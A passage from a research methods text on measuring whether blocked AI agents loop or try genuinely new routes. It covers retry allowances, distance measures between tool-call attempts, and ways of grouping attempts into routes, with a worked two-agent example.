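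There is some evidence that a larger model makes better use of its record. At 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs, Chen and colleagues compared the model's next step with and without the record of its latest completed call. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. This result is not directly comparable with Gumaan's, because Qwen3-8B had chosen these calls itself and they had not necessarily failed. Gumaan inserted faulty calls that the models would rarely have written on their own, so copying could raise the probability of those calls much more.

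More capable models still loop, especially when the harness shortens their history. On tasks long enough for the harness to summarise earlier steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 61.9% of runs with summaries and 33.1% with the full history. Two agents' loop rates are therefore comparable only if their harnesses manage context the same way.

### When a repeat is reasonable

An agent can sensibly repeat an action to check whether a server has recovered, and an agent waiting for a long job has to keep checking whether the job has finished.

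Chen and colleagues allow for such repeats by calling a repeat informative if it produces a new observation. When the harness summarised Qwen3-8B's history, 24.9% of its steps were loops and 10.6% were informative repeats, so about 30% of all its repeats returned something new. The drawback is that this scores the outcome of a repeat rather than the decision to make it. If two agents retry after the same timeout and the server has recovered for only one of them, the other agent's retry counts as a loop even though both made the same choice.

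*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a step loop as repeating earlier steps "without justification". This is closer to what we want to know, but it requires judging what counts as a justification. Their system uses a language model to make such judgements, which adds another possible source of error to a measure that was meant to need little computation.

A simpler option is to set an allowance for retries before the runs. For example, the experimenter could excuse the first retry of each route, whatever its wording, if the error might have been temporary, and count every later one. Suppose all the errors in the example were vague, such as "request failed". X's attempt 1 and Y's attempts 1 and 6 would be excused, and the route-level rates would fall to 4 in 6 for X and 1 in 6 for Y. X's exact repeat would still count because X had already used its database allowance,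 but Y's exact repeat would not count. If the errors had shown that both the database and the API were offline until Monday, no retry would be excused and the rates would stay at 5 in 6 and 3 in 6. Since the allowance is a judgement call, it makes sense to report the rates with and without it.

The experimenter can also test whether an agent retries selectively. Chen and colleagues compared points where Qwen3-8B had looped with points where an earlier call to the same action had returned something different, so that another try was reasonable. With the record in context, the model repeated the call in 16.5% of samples at the looping points and 51.7% at the points where a retry was reasonable. A study of blocked agents could run each task with a temporary fault and again with a permanent one, using error messages that let the agent tell them apart. An agent that retries equally often in both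 cases is probably retrying by habit.

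## Measuring the distance between two attempts

A repeat rate only counts attempts that match an earlier one, so it misses partial similarity. For example, Agent Y's file export and its dashboard attempt both end by computing a total. A *distance* is a number for how different two attempts are, usually from 0 for identical attempts to 1 for attempts with nothing in common. Averages, groupings and novelty scores are all calculated from distances, so a flaw in the distance affects them too.

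Much of the groundwork comes from diverse planning, a branch of automated planning that looks for several different plans for the same problem. *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans* (Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues, 2007) proposed comparing plans by their actions, the states they pass through, or their causal links, which record what each action supplies to later ones. One intended use was a web service that keeps spare plans, so that if one fails, the next is less likely to fail at the same time. A blocked agent needs the same kind of backup. The main difference is that a planner picks its actions from a fixed list, while a language model can write endless versions of the same call.

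### Overlap between sets of actions

The simplest distance counts the actions that two attempts have in common. If A(p) is the set of actions in attempt p, the *Jaccard distance* between attempts p and q is

d(p, q) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(q)| / |A(p) ∪ A(q)|

Y's file export uses three tools (list files, read file, compute) and its dashboard attempt uses two (open page, compute). The two attempts share one of the four distinct tools, so their distance is 3/4.

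The measured distance depends on what counts as an action. Planners normally include the arguments, so driving truck 0 and driving truck 1 are different actions. Under this rule, every new wording of a language model's query is a new action. The mean distance over all 15 pairs of attempts is then 14/15, or 0.93, for both X and Y, because each agent has only one pair of identical attempts. If only tool names count, the means are 0.33 for X and 0.85 for Y.

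Sets also leave out order and repetition. Suppose one attempt changes a setting and then reruns a report, while another takes the same two steps in the reverse order. The distance between them is 0, although only the first could have fixed the report. An attempt that calls one tool thirty times is also at distance 0 from an attempt that calls it once.

### Edit distance on tool names

*Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

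d(p, q) = edit(p, q) / max(|p|, |q|)

To find the numerator, a program fills in a table in which D(i, j) is the fewest edits needed to turn the first i calls of one attempt into the first j calls of the other. The program starts with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other entry is the smallest of three totals: D(i−1, j) + 1 for deleting a call, D(i, j−1) + 1 for inserting one, and D(i−1, j−1) + s for substituting one, where s is 0 if the two tool names match and 1 if they don't. *GRAFT* (2026), a study of tool planning, uses this normalised distance to score planned tool sequences against correct ones.

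Turning Y's file export into its dashboard attempt takes two edits, deleting "list files" and replacing "read file" with "open page", while "compute" stays. The longer attempt has three calls, so the distance is 2/3. A database query and the file export share no tools. Turning the query into the export takes one substitution and two insertions, so their distance is 3/3 = 1.

X's six attempts form 15 pairs. The ten pairs of database queries have distance 0 because the tool name is the same, and the five pairs that include the file export have distance 1. The mean is 5/15 = 0.33. Two of Y's 15 pairs have distance 0 (the two database queries, and the API call with its repeat), one has distance 2/3, and the other twelve have distance 1. The mean is (12 + 2/3)/15 = 0.84.

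The distance of 2/3 is arguably too low. The two attempts follow different routes, since a blank column in the export file would not stop the dashboard attempt. The distance is below 1 only because both attempts use the same tool to add up their figures.

Comparing tool names is much less useful when an agent has one general-purpose tool. Many coding agents do nearly everything through a terminal, so any two of their single-call attempts have a distance of 0. The analyst then has to compare something inside the call, such as the name of the program the command runs.

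Yagubyan used this distance to study how consistently agents behave when nothing changes between runs. The study's *tool sequence similarity* is 1 minus the mean distance over all pairs of runs. It would be 0.67 for X's attempts and 0.16 for Y's. Six models each ran 19 tasks ten times. The combinations of model and task with above-median similarity succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the less consistent half.

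Part of that gap may come from the tasks. Vague instructions lowered the similarity from 0.89 to 0.79, and may also have made success harder. The result doesn't apply to blocked agents, because Yagubyan injected no failures and an agent had little reason to depart from a sequence that worked. After a block, high similarity to the failed attempt may mean the agent is stuck.

### Agreement between arguments

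Yagubyan's second measure, *argument consistency*, compares what the agent put into its calls. If f(c) is the set of argument names and values in call c, the agreement between calls c and c′ is

|f(c) ∩ f(c′)| / |f(c) ∪ f(c′)|

A request for quarter 3 in region EU and a request for quarter 3 in region US contain three distinct name–value pairs between them and share one, so they score 1/3. The measure compares the first call in one run with the first call in the other, the second with the second, and so on, then averages the scores over every position that both runs reach.

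If calls to different tools score 0, as Yagubyan intends, X's attempts score 1/15 and Y's score 1/16, so the two agents look almost the same. Each agent has one pair of attempts whose first calls match exactly. Y has a sixteenth comparison because its file export attempt and its dashboard attempt both reach a second step, but one reads a file at that step and the other computes a total. The two computations are never compared because one is a third step and the other a second. Yagubyan lists this misalignment as a limitation. *Agent WARPP* (2025), a framework for keeping agents to a set workflow, avoids it by matching arguments by tool name instead of position.

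The formula can also give calls to different tools a score above 0, because f(c) leaves out the tool's name. For example, a database query and an API call that both specify quarter 3 would share a name–value pair.

In Yagubyan's runs, argument consistency had no significant relation to success (r = 0.12). Yagubyan's explanation is that most of the variation was harmless, such as looking up "alice" instead of "Alice" where the search ignores capitals. After a block, most argument changes will be just as harmless, but a few will matter a great deal. For example, an agent that points the same query tool at a backup server has found a new route by changing one argument.

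One compromise is to keep the edit distance but count a change of arguments as less than a change of tool. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow required procedures, counts a substitution as 0 for an exact match, 0.5 for the same tool with different arguments, and 1 for a different tool. In its worked example, an agent calls the first tool with a wrong argument, makes an unnecessary call, and then makes the last call correctly, for a total of 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5.

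With these weights, again divided by the longer length, the mean distances are 0.63 for X and 0.89 for Y. The gap between the agents is half what it was with tool names alone, because each pair of differently worded queries now adds 0.5 to X's edit distance.

### Costs that depend on the type of tool

Ordinary edit distance charges the same for replacing one flight search with another as for replacing a flight search with a cancellation. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, ran into this problem while building a test for customer-service agents. They generated 2,000 sequences of tools for each of three domains, such as airline bookings, and wanted to keep a small, varied selection. Ordinary edit distance often grouped sequences that differed in important ways, so they changed the substitution cost:

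| Tools | Substitution cost |
|---|---|
| Same tool | 0 |
| Same type and same group | 0.33 |
| Same type, different group | 0.66 |
| Different types | 1 |

A tool's type is whether it reads data or changes it, and general tools such as a calculator count as reading. Its group is the first word of its name, so search_direct_flight and search_onestop_flight belong to one group. Insertions and deletions still cost 1. With the new costs, the clusters they show correspond to recognisable requests, such as demanding a refund, while ordinary edit distance mixed in unrelated steps. They compared a few examples by eye and chose the weights by hand.

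They report that the mean weighted distance between tasks rose by up to 124% compared with the test they were extending. The largest rise was in the airline tasks, from 3.76 to 8.42, but the average solution there also grew from 2.84 calls to 11.36. They did not divide the distance by length, and longer sequences have more room to differ, so much of the increase probably comes from length. Their appendix has a fairer comparison, in which they asked GPT-6 Luna to write 100 airline sequences with the same lengths as 100 of their own. The mean distance was 3.51 for their sequences and 3.34 for the model's, a difference of about 5%. An analyst comparing agents whose attempts differ in length should therefore normalise the distance by length.

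These costs suit a blocked agent less well. Keren and colleagues wanted similar functions to count as close, but a good alternative route often has the same function as the blocked one and depends on something else. All the tools in the example read data, so replacing the database query with the API call costs 0.66 if their names begin with different words. The means, divided by length, are then 0.30 for X and 0.67 for Y. If the company had named the two tools get_sales_from_database and get_sales_from_api, the cost would fall to 0.33, although only one of them needs the offline database.

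### Sequences of states

Two attempts can also be compared by what they do to the environment. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, write a state as the set of facts that are true at one moment, and define the distance between two states as

Δ(s, s′) = 1 − |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′|

For a plan with k steps and a shorter one with k′ steps, the distance between their sequences of states is

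d(p, q) = (1/k) [ Δ(s₁, s′₁) + … + Δ(sₖ′, s′ₖ′) + (k − k′) ]

The last term gives every extra step of the longer plan the maximum distance of 1. Their alternative rule assumes that the shorter plan stays in its final state and compares each extra step with that state. The choice of rule can change the distance a lot. In their example, two plans with no actions in common are at distance 1 when compared by actions. When compared by states, they are at distance 13/18 (0.72) under the first rule and 0.5 under the second.

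State distance can show that different actions had the same effects. Srivastava and colleagues give an example of two plans that share only their first action but pass through identical states, so their state distance is 0.

The distance fails when the agent only looks things up. Nothing that X and Y do changes the company's systems, so under the second rule every distance is 0. Under the first, the mean is 0.22 for X and 0.33 for Y, but those numbers come entirely from differences in the number of steps. To make the distance useful here, the analyst would have to count the information the agent has obtained, such as a list of files or the contents of a page, as part of the state.

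The choice of facts affects the result in other tasks too. Abdelwahed and colleagues report a similarity of 0.79 when comparing the states of two delivery plans that differ only in which truck they use. This is much higher than when comparing their actions, because most of the facts concern the crates, which end up in the same places either way. Recording hundreds of facts that no attempt affects can make any two attempts look alike.

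### Dynamic time warping

Comparing states step by step also penalises differences in timing. If two agents do the same things but one starts with an extra check, all its later steps are one place behind and may not match the other agent's. *Dynamic time warping* allows for this by stretching the sequences to find the alignment with the smallest total distance. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of how language models' reasoning paths diverge, gives the rule for filling in a table like the one for edit distance. Each entry is the distance c(i, j) between step i of one sequence and step j of the other, plus the smallest of the three entries that are one step back in the first sequence, in the second, or in both. The alignment has to begin at both first steps, end at both last steps and never go backwards. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) adds the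 common restriction |i − j| ≤ w, which stops the alignment from matching steps more than w places apart.

The analyst can apply the method to states, actions or both. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) calculates the distance between agents and people separately for states and actions, since an agent may reach the same states as a person through different actions.

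The choice of method may matter little when each step is a list of numbers. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) compared the paths that optimisation algorithms take towards a solution. Time warping, the mean pairwise distance and a form of edit distance ranked pairs of algorithms in much the same order. Cosine similarity, which compares the direction of movement, agreed with them much less.

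Time warping and edit distance differ more for tool calls, because time warping lets one step match many. One database query and the same query made five times in a row have a time-warping distance of 0 but a normalised edit distance of 4/5. Ignoring repeats helps when an agent is only checking whether a job has finished, but it also hides an agent that is looping.

Time warping can also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two attempts is never more than the distance through a third. Some grouping methods rely on this rule. Suppose c is 0 when tool names match and 1 otherwise. The distance between a single database query and a sequence of three API calls is then 3, but the distance through a database query followed by one API call is only 1 + 1 = 2.

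### Causal links

A causal link records that one action produced something a later action used. Nguyen and colleagues apply the Jaccard formula to the set C(p) of such links in a plan:

d(p, q) = 1 − |C(p) ∩ C(q)| / |C(p) ∪ C(q)|

Causal-link distance comes closest to the definition of a route because it compares what each attempt depends on. In one example, two plans share two of their four actions, so their action distance is 0.5. Their causal-link distance is slightly larger, at 4/7, because the actions that differ rely on different facts.

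A planner's action definitions state what each action needs and produces, but researchers have to infer this from an agent's log. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links two calls when an argument of the later one comes from the result of the earlier one. Matching text alone produced too many false links, since a date or customer number can appear in both places by coincidence, so a language model checked whether each value came from the earlier result or was already known, for example because the user had supplied it.

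To detect models that had picked up their habits from another model, Yang and colleagues reduced the links between calls to three features: how often calls reuse earlier results, how long the longest chain is, and how often several later calls use the same result. Two attempts could match on all three while depending on completely different resources, so a study of routes should compare the links themselves.

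Most attempts in the example consist of one call, so they contain no links between calls. Planners handle this by adding an imaginary first action that supplies whatever exists at the start and an imaginary last action that requires the goal. A database query then has two links, one from the database to the query and one from the query to the sales total. Neither link depends on the query's wording, so all of X's queries are at distance 0 from each other.

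The file export has four links: the stored files to the listing, the listing to the reading step, the reading step to the computation, and the computation to the total. The dashboard attempt has three links and shares only the last one with the file export. The two attempts therefore share one of six distinct links, which gives a distance of 1 − 1/6 = 5/6. Their edit distance is 2/3. The mean link distance over all pairs is 0.33 for X and 0.86 for Y. Because every attempt failed, these are the links each attempt needed, and some of them never formed.

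Causal links taken from a log miss dependencies that the agent never sees. For example, if a company's dashboard gets its figures from the live database, querying the database and checking the dashboard would look unrelated in the log, even though the same fault would stop both.

### Padding and reordering

Adding useless steps to an attempt, or changing the order of its steps, can make it look like a new route. Suppose an agent repeats a three-action file export but also checks the clock, lists an unrelated folder and opens a help page. Three of the six actions in the new attempt are new, so the Jaccard distance and the normalised edit distance are both 0.5, even though the route is the same. Reordering affects only measures that depend on order. If an agent runs two independent checks and later repeats them in the opposite order, the Jaccard distance is 0 but the normalised edit distance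 is 1, the highest possible value.

The problem is common in automated planning. *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning* (Roberts, Howe and Ray, 2014) found plans with 10 to 30 unnecessary actions, some of which picked up a crate and put it down again. In four of its five problem domains, a search that chose actions at random produced more diverse plans than two searches that took the goal into account. An agent that acts aimlessly could score well for the same reason.

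Their first remedy was to count only unique plans, excluding any plan that merely reorders another or adds actions to it. On a set of warehouse problems, this reduced one planner's 1,848 plans to 54. But another planner produced 18,038 plans for the same domain, and 17,991 of them remained. Many of these still contained a lot of unnecessary actions, but they were counted because the set contained no shorter versions of them.

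To detect that, Roberts and colleagues used a *parsimony ratio*. They searched for the shortest working plan that used only the original plan's actions, then divided its length by the original's. The ratio averaged 0.53 for the second planner, so only about half of a typical plan was necessary.

That search needs a formal model of the task, but causal links offer a rough substitute. The analyst can start from the failed call, keep the calls that directly or indirectly supplied what it needed, and discard the rest before measuring distance. If the analyst compares the remaining links, swapping two independent steps doesn't change the distance, because the links stay the same. This method discards precautions, such as checking that a file is up to date, so it is unsuitable for studying how careful an agent is.

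Required steps, such as a login that every attempt must begin with, cause the opposite error by making attempts look more alike than they are. Yang and colleagues treat a tool as required if every model that succeeded at a task used it, and they leave required tools out when comparing which tools two models choose. Their rule would not remove the shared computation from the example, because the API returns the total directly, without needing that computation.

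### Embedding distance

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two embeddings x and y is the cosine distance:

d(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Distances between text embeddings often don't reflect differences in strategy, because an embedding mixes the route with the topic and wording. For example, a database query and an API call that both retrieve third-quarter sales may be closer together than two database queries written in different styles. Embeddings are still appealing for free-text logs because they can be used without listing the tools or deciding what counts as an action.

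Embedding-based similarity scores can also fall in a narrow range. Yang and colleagues used one such measure, BERTScore, to compare 18 models' responses with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its thinking mode, and every score was between 0.889 and 0.951. On the same tasks, the similarity between graphs of the models' tool calls ranged from 59.1% to 82.6%. Scores in a narrow range may still rank models sensibly, but they make it hard to pick a threshold at which two attempts count as different.

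### Choosing a distance

The choice depends mostly on what the log contains. For the two agents, the main options give these means:

| Data available | Distance | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | Normalised edit distance | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Full arguments | Edit distance, 0.5 for changed arguments | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Full arguments and results | Causal links, including resources | 0.33 | 0.86 |
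| Environment states | State sequences, by the two rules for extra steps | 0.22 or 0 | 0.33 or 0 |
| Formal model of the task | Landmarks | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Normalised edit distance is a sensible default when comparing tool names alone, provided that different routes use different tools. Jaccard distance on tool names is better if the agent often makes independent calls in different orders.

When the log includes full arguments, it is usually better not to count every change to them. The analyst can instead treat only the arguments that name a resource, such as a server address, a file path or a web page, as part of the tool's name. A reworded query to the same server is then at distance 0 from the original, while the same query to a backup server is at distance 1. If the log also includes results, working out the causal links is worth the extra effort for attempts with several steps.

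Comparing environment states is most useful when the agent changes its environment, for example by editing files or making bookings, and when the harness can save a snapshot after each step. Time warping is a reasonable addition if the attempts differ mainly in pace.

A formal model specifies what every action needs and produces, so it allows exact causal links and parsimony ratios. It also allows the distance that Bryce proposes in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* to handle plans that look different but are effectively the same. A *landmark* is something that every successful plan must achieve, and a disjunctive landmark is a set of options, at least one of which every successful plan must achieve. In the example, any agent must get its figures from the database, the export, the API, the dashboard or the finance bot. If we set the distance between two attempts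 to 0 when they use the same source and 1 otherwise, the file export and the dashboard attempt are now at distance 1, and Y's mean is 13/15. Such models are rare outside planning research and small simulated environments because someone has to write each one.

If people have already judged some of the attempts, the analyst can also combine several distances and fit the combination to those judgements. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) did this in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, using the action, causal-link and state distances to predict how closely a robot's plan would match what people expected. For blocked agents, people would instead judge whether two attempts follow the same route.

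## Grouping attempts into routes and removing rewordings

A mean distance doesn't show how many routes an agent tried, because two attempts at distance 0.5 might follow one route or two. For X and Y, a person could read all twelve attempts and label each with a route class. A test with thousands of runs needs a procedure, and researchers use four: rules written for each task, features chosen in advance, clustering on distances, and a language model judge.

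Any of these can wrongly merge two routes or wrongly split one. Splitting is the worse error after a block, because a stuck agent produces many rewordings, each of which could be wrongly split off. Suppose a method counts one rewording in ten as a new route. X reworded its first database query three times, so its expected count rises only from 2 to 2.3. An agent that reworded the query 30 times would gain three false routes on average, so staying stuck longer would make it look more inventive.

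### Rules written for each task

The most direct method is to write the rules before looking at any logs. The evaluator lists the resources an agent could use to reach the goal, then writes a pattern for each that matches the tool's name and whichever argument names the resource. In the example, any query to the sales server goes in the database class, and any attempt that opens a stored sales file goes in the file export class. Attempts that match no pattern go in an "other" class, which a person reads.

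If attempt A shares a class with B, and B with C, then A must share a class with C. Asking whether one fault would stop both attempts doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the dashboard drew its figures from the live database. A database failure would stop both a query and the dashboard, but a failure of the dashboard's web server would stop only the dashboard. Whether the two attempts follow the same route would depend on which component failed first. The evaluator can avoid this by defining the classes relative to the first block. Every attempt that needs the failed component belongs to the blocked route, whatever tool it uses, and the source of the data determines the class of every other attempt.

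The number of classes depends on how finely the evaluator divides the resources. If the main sales server is offline, a backup server should be its own class. But if someone has deleted the sales table and the backup copies every change, both servers should be in the same class.

Rules are inexpensive and anyone can check them, but they tend to sort calls by their surface form. Dar (2026) compares several ways of assigning steps to categories in *Taxi*, a system for sorting the steps in agents' logs. Text patterns add no cost per step, but they leave some steps unassigned and define each category by its surface form. A language model can cover every step and work from a written definition, but it costs the most and has to run again whenever someone edits the categories.

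A careless rule can produce almost as many classes as there are runs, which means it has hardly grouped anything. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) counted each distinct sequence of attack phases as a strategy and found 98 strategies in 100 runs of GPT-4o-mini. Some of those may have been real alternatives, but under this rule, a run that differs from another only by repeating a phase also counts as a new strategy.

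### Features fixed in advance

Rules for one task are little help with the next, so some researchers choose a few features that apply to many tasks. Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2024), in *Behaviour Planning*, build a grid called a *behaviour space*, an idea they take from work on evolutionary algorithms. Each dimension is a feature of a plan, such as its length, the number of resources it uses, or the order in which it achieves its subgoals. One function reads the feature's value from the plan, and another can round that value into a range. A plan's *behaviour* is the resulting list of values:

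b(p) = ⟨f₁(p), f₂(p), …, fₙ(p)⟩

Plans with the same list belong to the same class, and the *behaviour count* of a set of plans is the number of different lists among those plans.

In their example, rovers have to collect a soil sample, a rock sample and an image, and the user cares about the order of collection and the number of rovers. They compare two sets of three plans:

| Measure | Plan set A | Plan set B |
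|---|---|---|
| Distance between actions | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Distance between states | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Behaviour count | 2 | 3 |

Both distances rank A as more diverse than B, although two of A's plans collect the samples in the same order with the same number of rovers. B is more diverse only to a user who cares about those two features, so this doesn't prove the distances wrong. But it shows that ranking by distance can reverse the ranking by the features the user had in mind.

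The number of classes depends on how many features the analyst picks and how finely each is divided. For example, three samples can come in six orders and a plan can use one or two rovers, which gives a grid of 12 cells. Numerical features need cut-off points. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2026) sorts plans for the town of St Andrews by scores for sustainability and land-use diversity, with the lowest range ending at 20%. A plan that scores 19% therefore shares a cell with one that scores 1% but not with one that scores 21%. The software for this case needs only a simulator, not a formal description of every action, which is closer to the conditions of an agent test.

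For X and Y, different features give different answers. Suppose wording C asks the database for monthly figures and the other wordings ask for the total:

| Features | Classes, X | Classes, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | 2 | 4 |
| Stored file or live service | 2 | 2 |
| Data source, and total or monthly figures | 3 | 4 |

The typical errors are using a feature too coarse to separate real alternatives and adding a feature that has nothing to do with the block. For example, asking for monthly figures doesn't help when the database is offline, so X's third class is a rewording.

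The choice of feature can also change which of two agents measures as more varied. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks and rewarded them for varying a feature chosen in advance. They measured variety by the distance between feature values rather than by counting cells. The agent rewarded for varying its types of action had a mean distance of 0.078 on that feature, against 0.060 for an agent rewarded for visiting different locations. The order reversed on locations, where the first agent had a mean distance of 0.100 and the second 0.132, so neither agent was more varied in general. Abdelwahed and colleagues accept that choosing features makes the measure less independent of the task. This seems acceptable for blocked agents, because what counts as another route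 depends on the task anyway.

### Clustering on distances

Clustering uses only the distances between attempts, so the analyst doesn't need to define a route. *Hierarchical clustering* starts with each attempt in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left. The analyst then chooses a cut, the largest distance at which a merge still counts, and the resulting groups become the classes.

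The analyst must also choose how to measure the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the distance between their two nearest members, which can create long chains where neighbouring attempts are similar but the two ends have little in common. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs of attempts, one from each group, and is less prone to chaining.

The number of classes depends largely on the cut. With the edit distance that adds 0.5 for changed arguments, two differently worded database queries are 0.5 apart, Y's file export and dashboard attempts are 0.83 apart, and every other pair of different routes is 1 apart.

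| Cut | Classes, X | Classes, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.83 | 2 | 4 |
| From 0.83 to just under 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only a cut between 0.5 and 0.83 gives the right counts, and an analyst who didn't already know the routes would have no particular reason to choose a cut in that range.

Larger datasets can be even more sensitive. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) clustered the runs of agents trained to control simulated machines, such as a cart that balances a pole (CartPole) and a one-legged robot (Hopper). It compared sequences of states by dynamic time warping and set the cut as a fraction of the largest merge distance. The table gives the average number of classes over five repetitions.

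| Task | Cut at 0.10 | Cut at 0.20 | Cut at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| MountainCar | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Acrobot | 279.0 | 130.6 | 54.8 |
| Hopper | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

Doubling the cut from 0.10 to 0.20 removes more than 90% of Hopper's classes and changes the ranking of the tasks by number of classes. Hopper has nearly four times as many classes as Acrobot at 0.10, fewer at 0.20, and about the same number at 0.30, so someone who reported a single cut could have reached any of those three conclusions. MountainCar's count barely changes, which is some evidence that its groups are real.

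These agents are not language models and their states are lists of numbers, so counts for tool calls may behave differently. It still makes sense to report several cuts. Defining the cut as a fraction of the largest distance also makes agents harder to compare, because one bizarre attempt raises the largest distance, and with it the cut, which merges other attempts. Clustering all the agents' attempts together with one cut holds every agent to the same standard.

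*Density clustering* finds regions where many points lie close together. The analyst doesn't choose the number of clusters but must set a minimum cluster size. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, used one such method, HDBSCAN, on up to 50 runs of each task. They embedded each action and its result, joined the two embeddings, and clustered the steps from all the runs together. They used a minimum cluster size of five and put steps that fitted no cluster into a single outlier state.

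That suits their purpose of predicting whether a run would succeed, but it works badly for rare routes. If we pooled the twelve attempts of X and Y with the same minimum, the seven database queries could form a cluster. The two file exports, two API calls and one dashboard attempt are each too few to form their own, so they would end up together in the outlier state or, at best, in one mixed cluster. Both agents would then appear to have used two classes. Density clustering is likely to discard unusual routes unless the sample is large, and these are often the routes an evaluator most wants to find.

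An analyst who clusters embeddings should probably leave out the agent's written reasoning. Gill and colleagues could read the reasoning of only one model, and adding it to the clusters lowered their prediction accuracy from 0.916 to 0.852, where 0.5 is chance. They measured success, not routes, but an agent can easily write a new plan and then repeat the same failed call.

Known examples are a better basis for a cutoff than intuition. *DivAlgo* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, took pairs of programs known to use different algorithms and placed its cutoff at their 10th percentile. If the cutoff is applied to distances, a rule like this will merge about one in ten pairs that are truly different. It doesn't limit how many rewordings will be counted as separate routes, so the analyst also needs a set of known rewordings.

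### A language model as judge

A language model can read the attempts and group them according to a written definition. *FlowBalance* (2026), which trains models on mathematical problems, does this in two steps. The first prompt extracts a short summary of the strategy from each solution, and includes an instruction not to repair faulty reasoning or replace the method with a cleaner one. The researchers then remove identifying information from the summaries, and a second prompt groups them. Summarising first removes much of the original wording before the solutions are compared. The grouping prompt also lists differences to ignore, such as notation, length and the order of equivalent calculations.

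The number of classes depends mainly on the definition and on what the judge should do when in doubt. A loose definition can reward rewording. Strands Agents' *Recovery Strategy Evaluator*, a tool for testing how agents respond to failed calls, uses a model to rate a run from 0 to 1. Its criteria treat a retry with different parameters as a different strategy, and a run that "retries with variation" scores 0.75. Agent X would probably pass on its database queries alone. In one of the documentation's examples, an agent repeats a failed flight search with a wider range of dates, then searches for hotels, and gets the top score of 1. The hotel search isn't another route to the flights, though it may well be good customer service.

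Judges are fairly reliable when they only have to pick labels from a fixed list. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared a judge with three people on 15,610 labels, nearly all of them for single actions. The judge agreed with each person on 92.7% to 99.0% of the labels for one set of coding tasks, and on 79.8% to 97.3% for a set of terminal tasks. Deciding whether two whole attempts follow the same route is harder, because the judge has to work out which of their differences matter.

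The judge typically errs by splitting attempts into too many groups. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in early trials that a judge with a simple prompt separated solutions that differed only in notation, formatting or an extra check. In their final prompt, they instruct the judge to merge solutions when a difference is ambiguous, and to finish by checking every pair of groups to see whether they differ only in execution.

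Long lists also cause practical problems. Lee and colleagues give the judge at most eight solutions at a time, take one representative from each resulting group, and ask the judge to group the representatives. The last step merges whole groups without splitting them, so it can't separate solutions that were wrongly grouped earlier. Shuffling the attempts and repeating the procedure would show how much the number of groups depends on which attempts the judge saw together.

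### When rewordings pass for strategies

The same study is the most thorough test of whether diversity measures can tell a new strategy from new phrasing, though it covers correct solutions to mathematical problems, not attempts by blocked agents. Lee and colleagues count two solutions as different approaches if they clearly differ in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

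The researchers collected 80 pairs of model-written solutions to 20 problems for people to label. Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees labelled them, with two independent labels for each pair. The two labels matched for 80% of pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% for algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, so people themselves are unsure when two solutions count as different approaches.

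Two common measures, one comparing pairs of adjacent words and the other comparing embeddings, often contradicted these labels. Both sometimes gave a large distance to solutions with the same approach and a small distance to solutions with different approaches.

One cause is that most solutions share text regardless of their approach. In one problem, the task is to find the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15. Six solutions all begin by dividing the opposite side into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then apply a standard formula for the bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. Only a small share of the text distinguishes the approaches. Across the 20 problems, the median overlap in words was 61.2%, and both measures were much worse at telling approaches apart on the problems with more overlap.

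The other cause is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These small local changes put solutions with the same approach further apart than original solutions with different approaches. Changing the whole layout as well made little further difference.

A larger test used GPT-5.2 as a judge. It matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, including 62 of the 64 where both people had agreed. It matched only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, which is no better than guessing, so it was reliable on clear cases but of little use on doubtful ones. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85% overall but matched only 57 of the 64 clear cases (89.1%).

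The judge then sorted solutions by approach for problems that allow at least three approaches, and the researchers tested five measures against the result. They drew two sets of four solutions, one covering exactly one more approach than the other, and checked how often each measure gave the set with more approaches the higher score. The measures did well at distinguishing sets with one approach from sets with two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. One measure has a language model break each solution into steps before comparing embeddings. In a separate test on single pairs of solutions, it did no better than counting shared word pairs.

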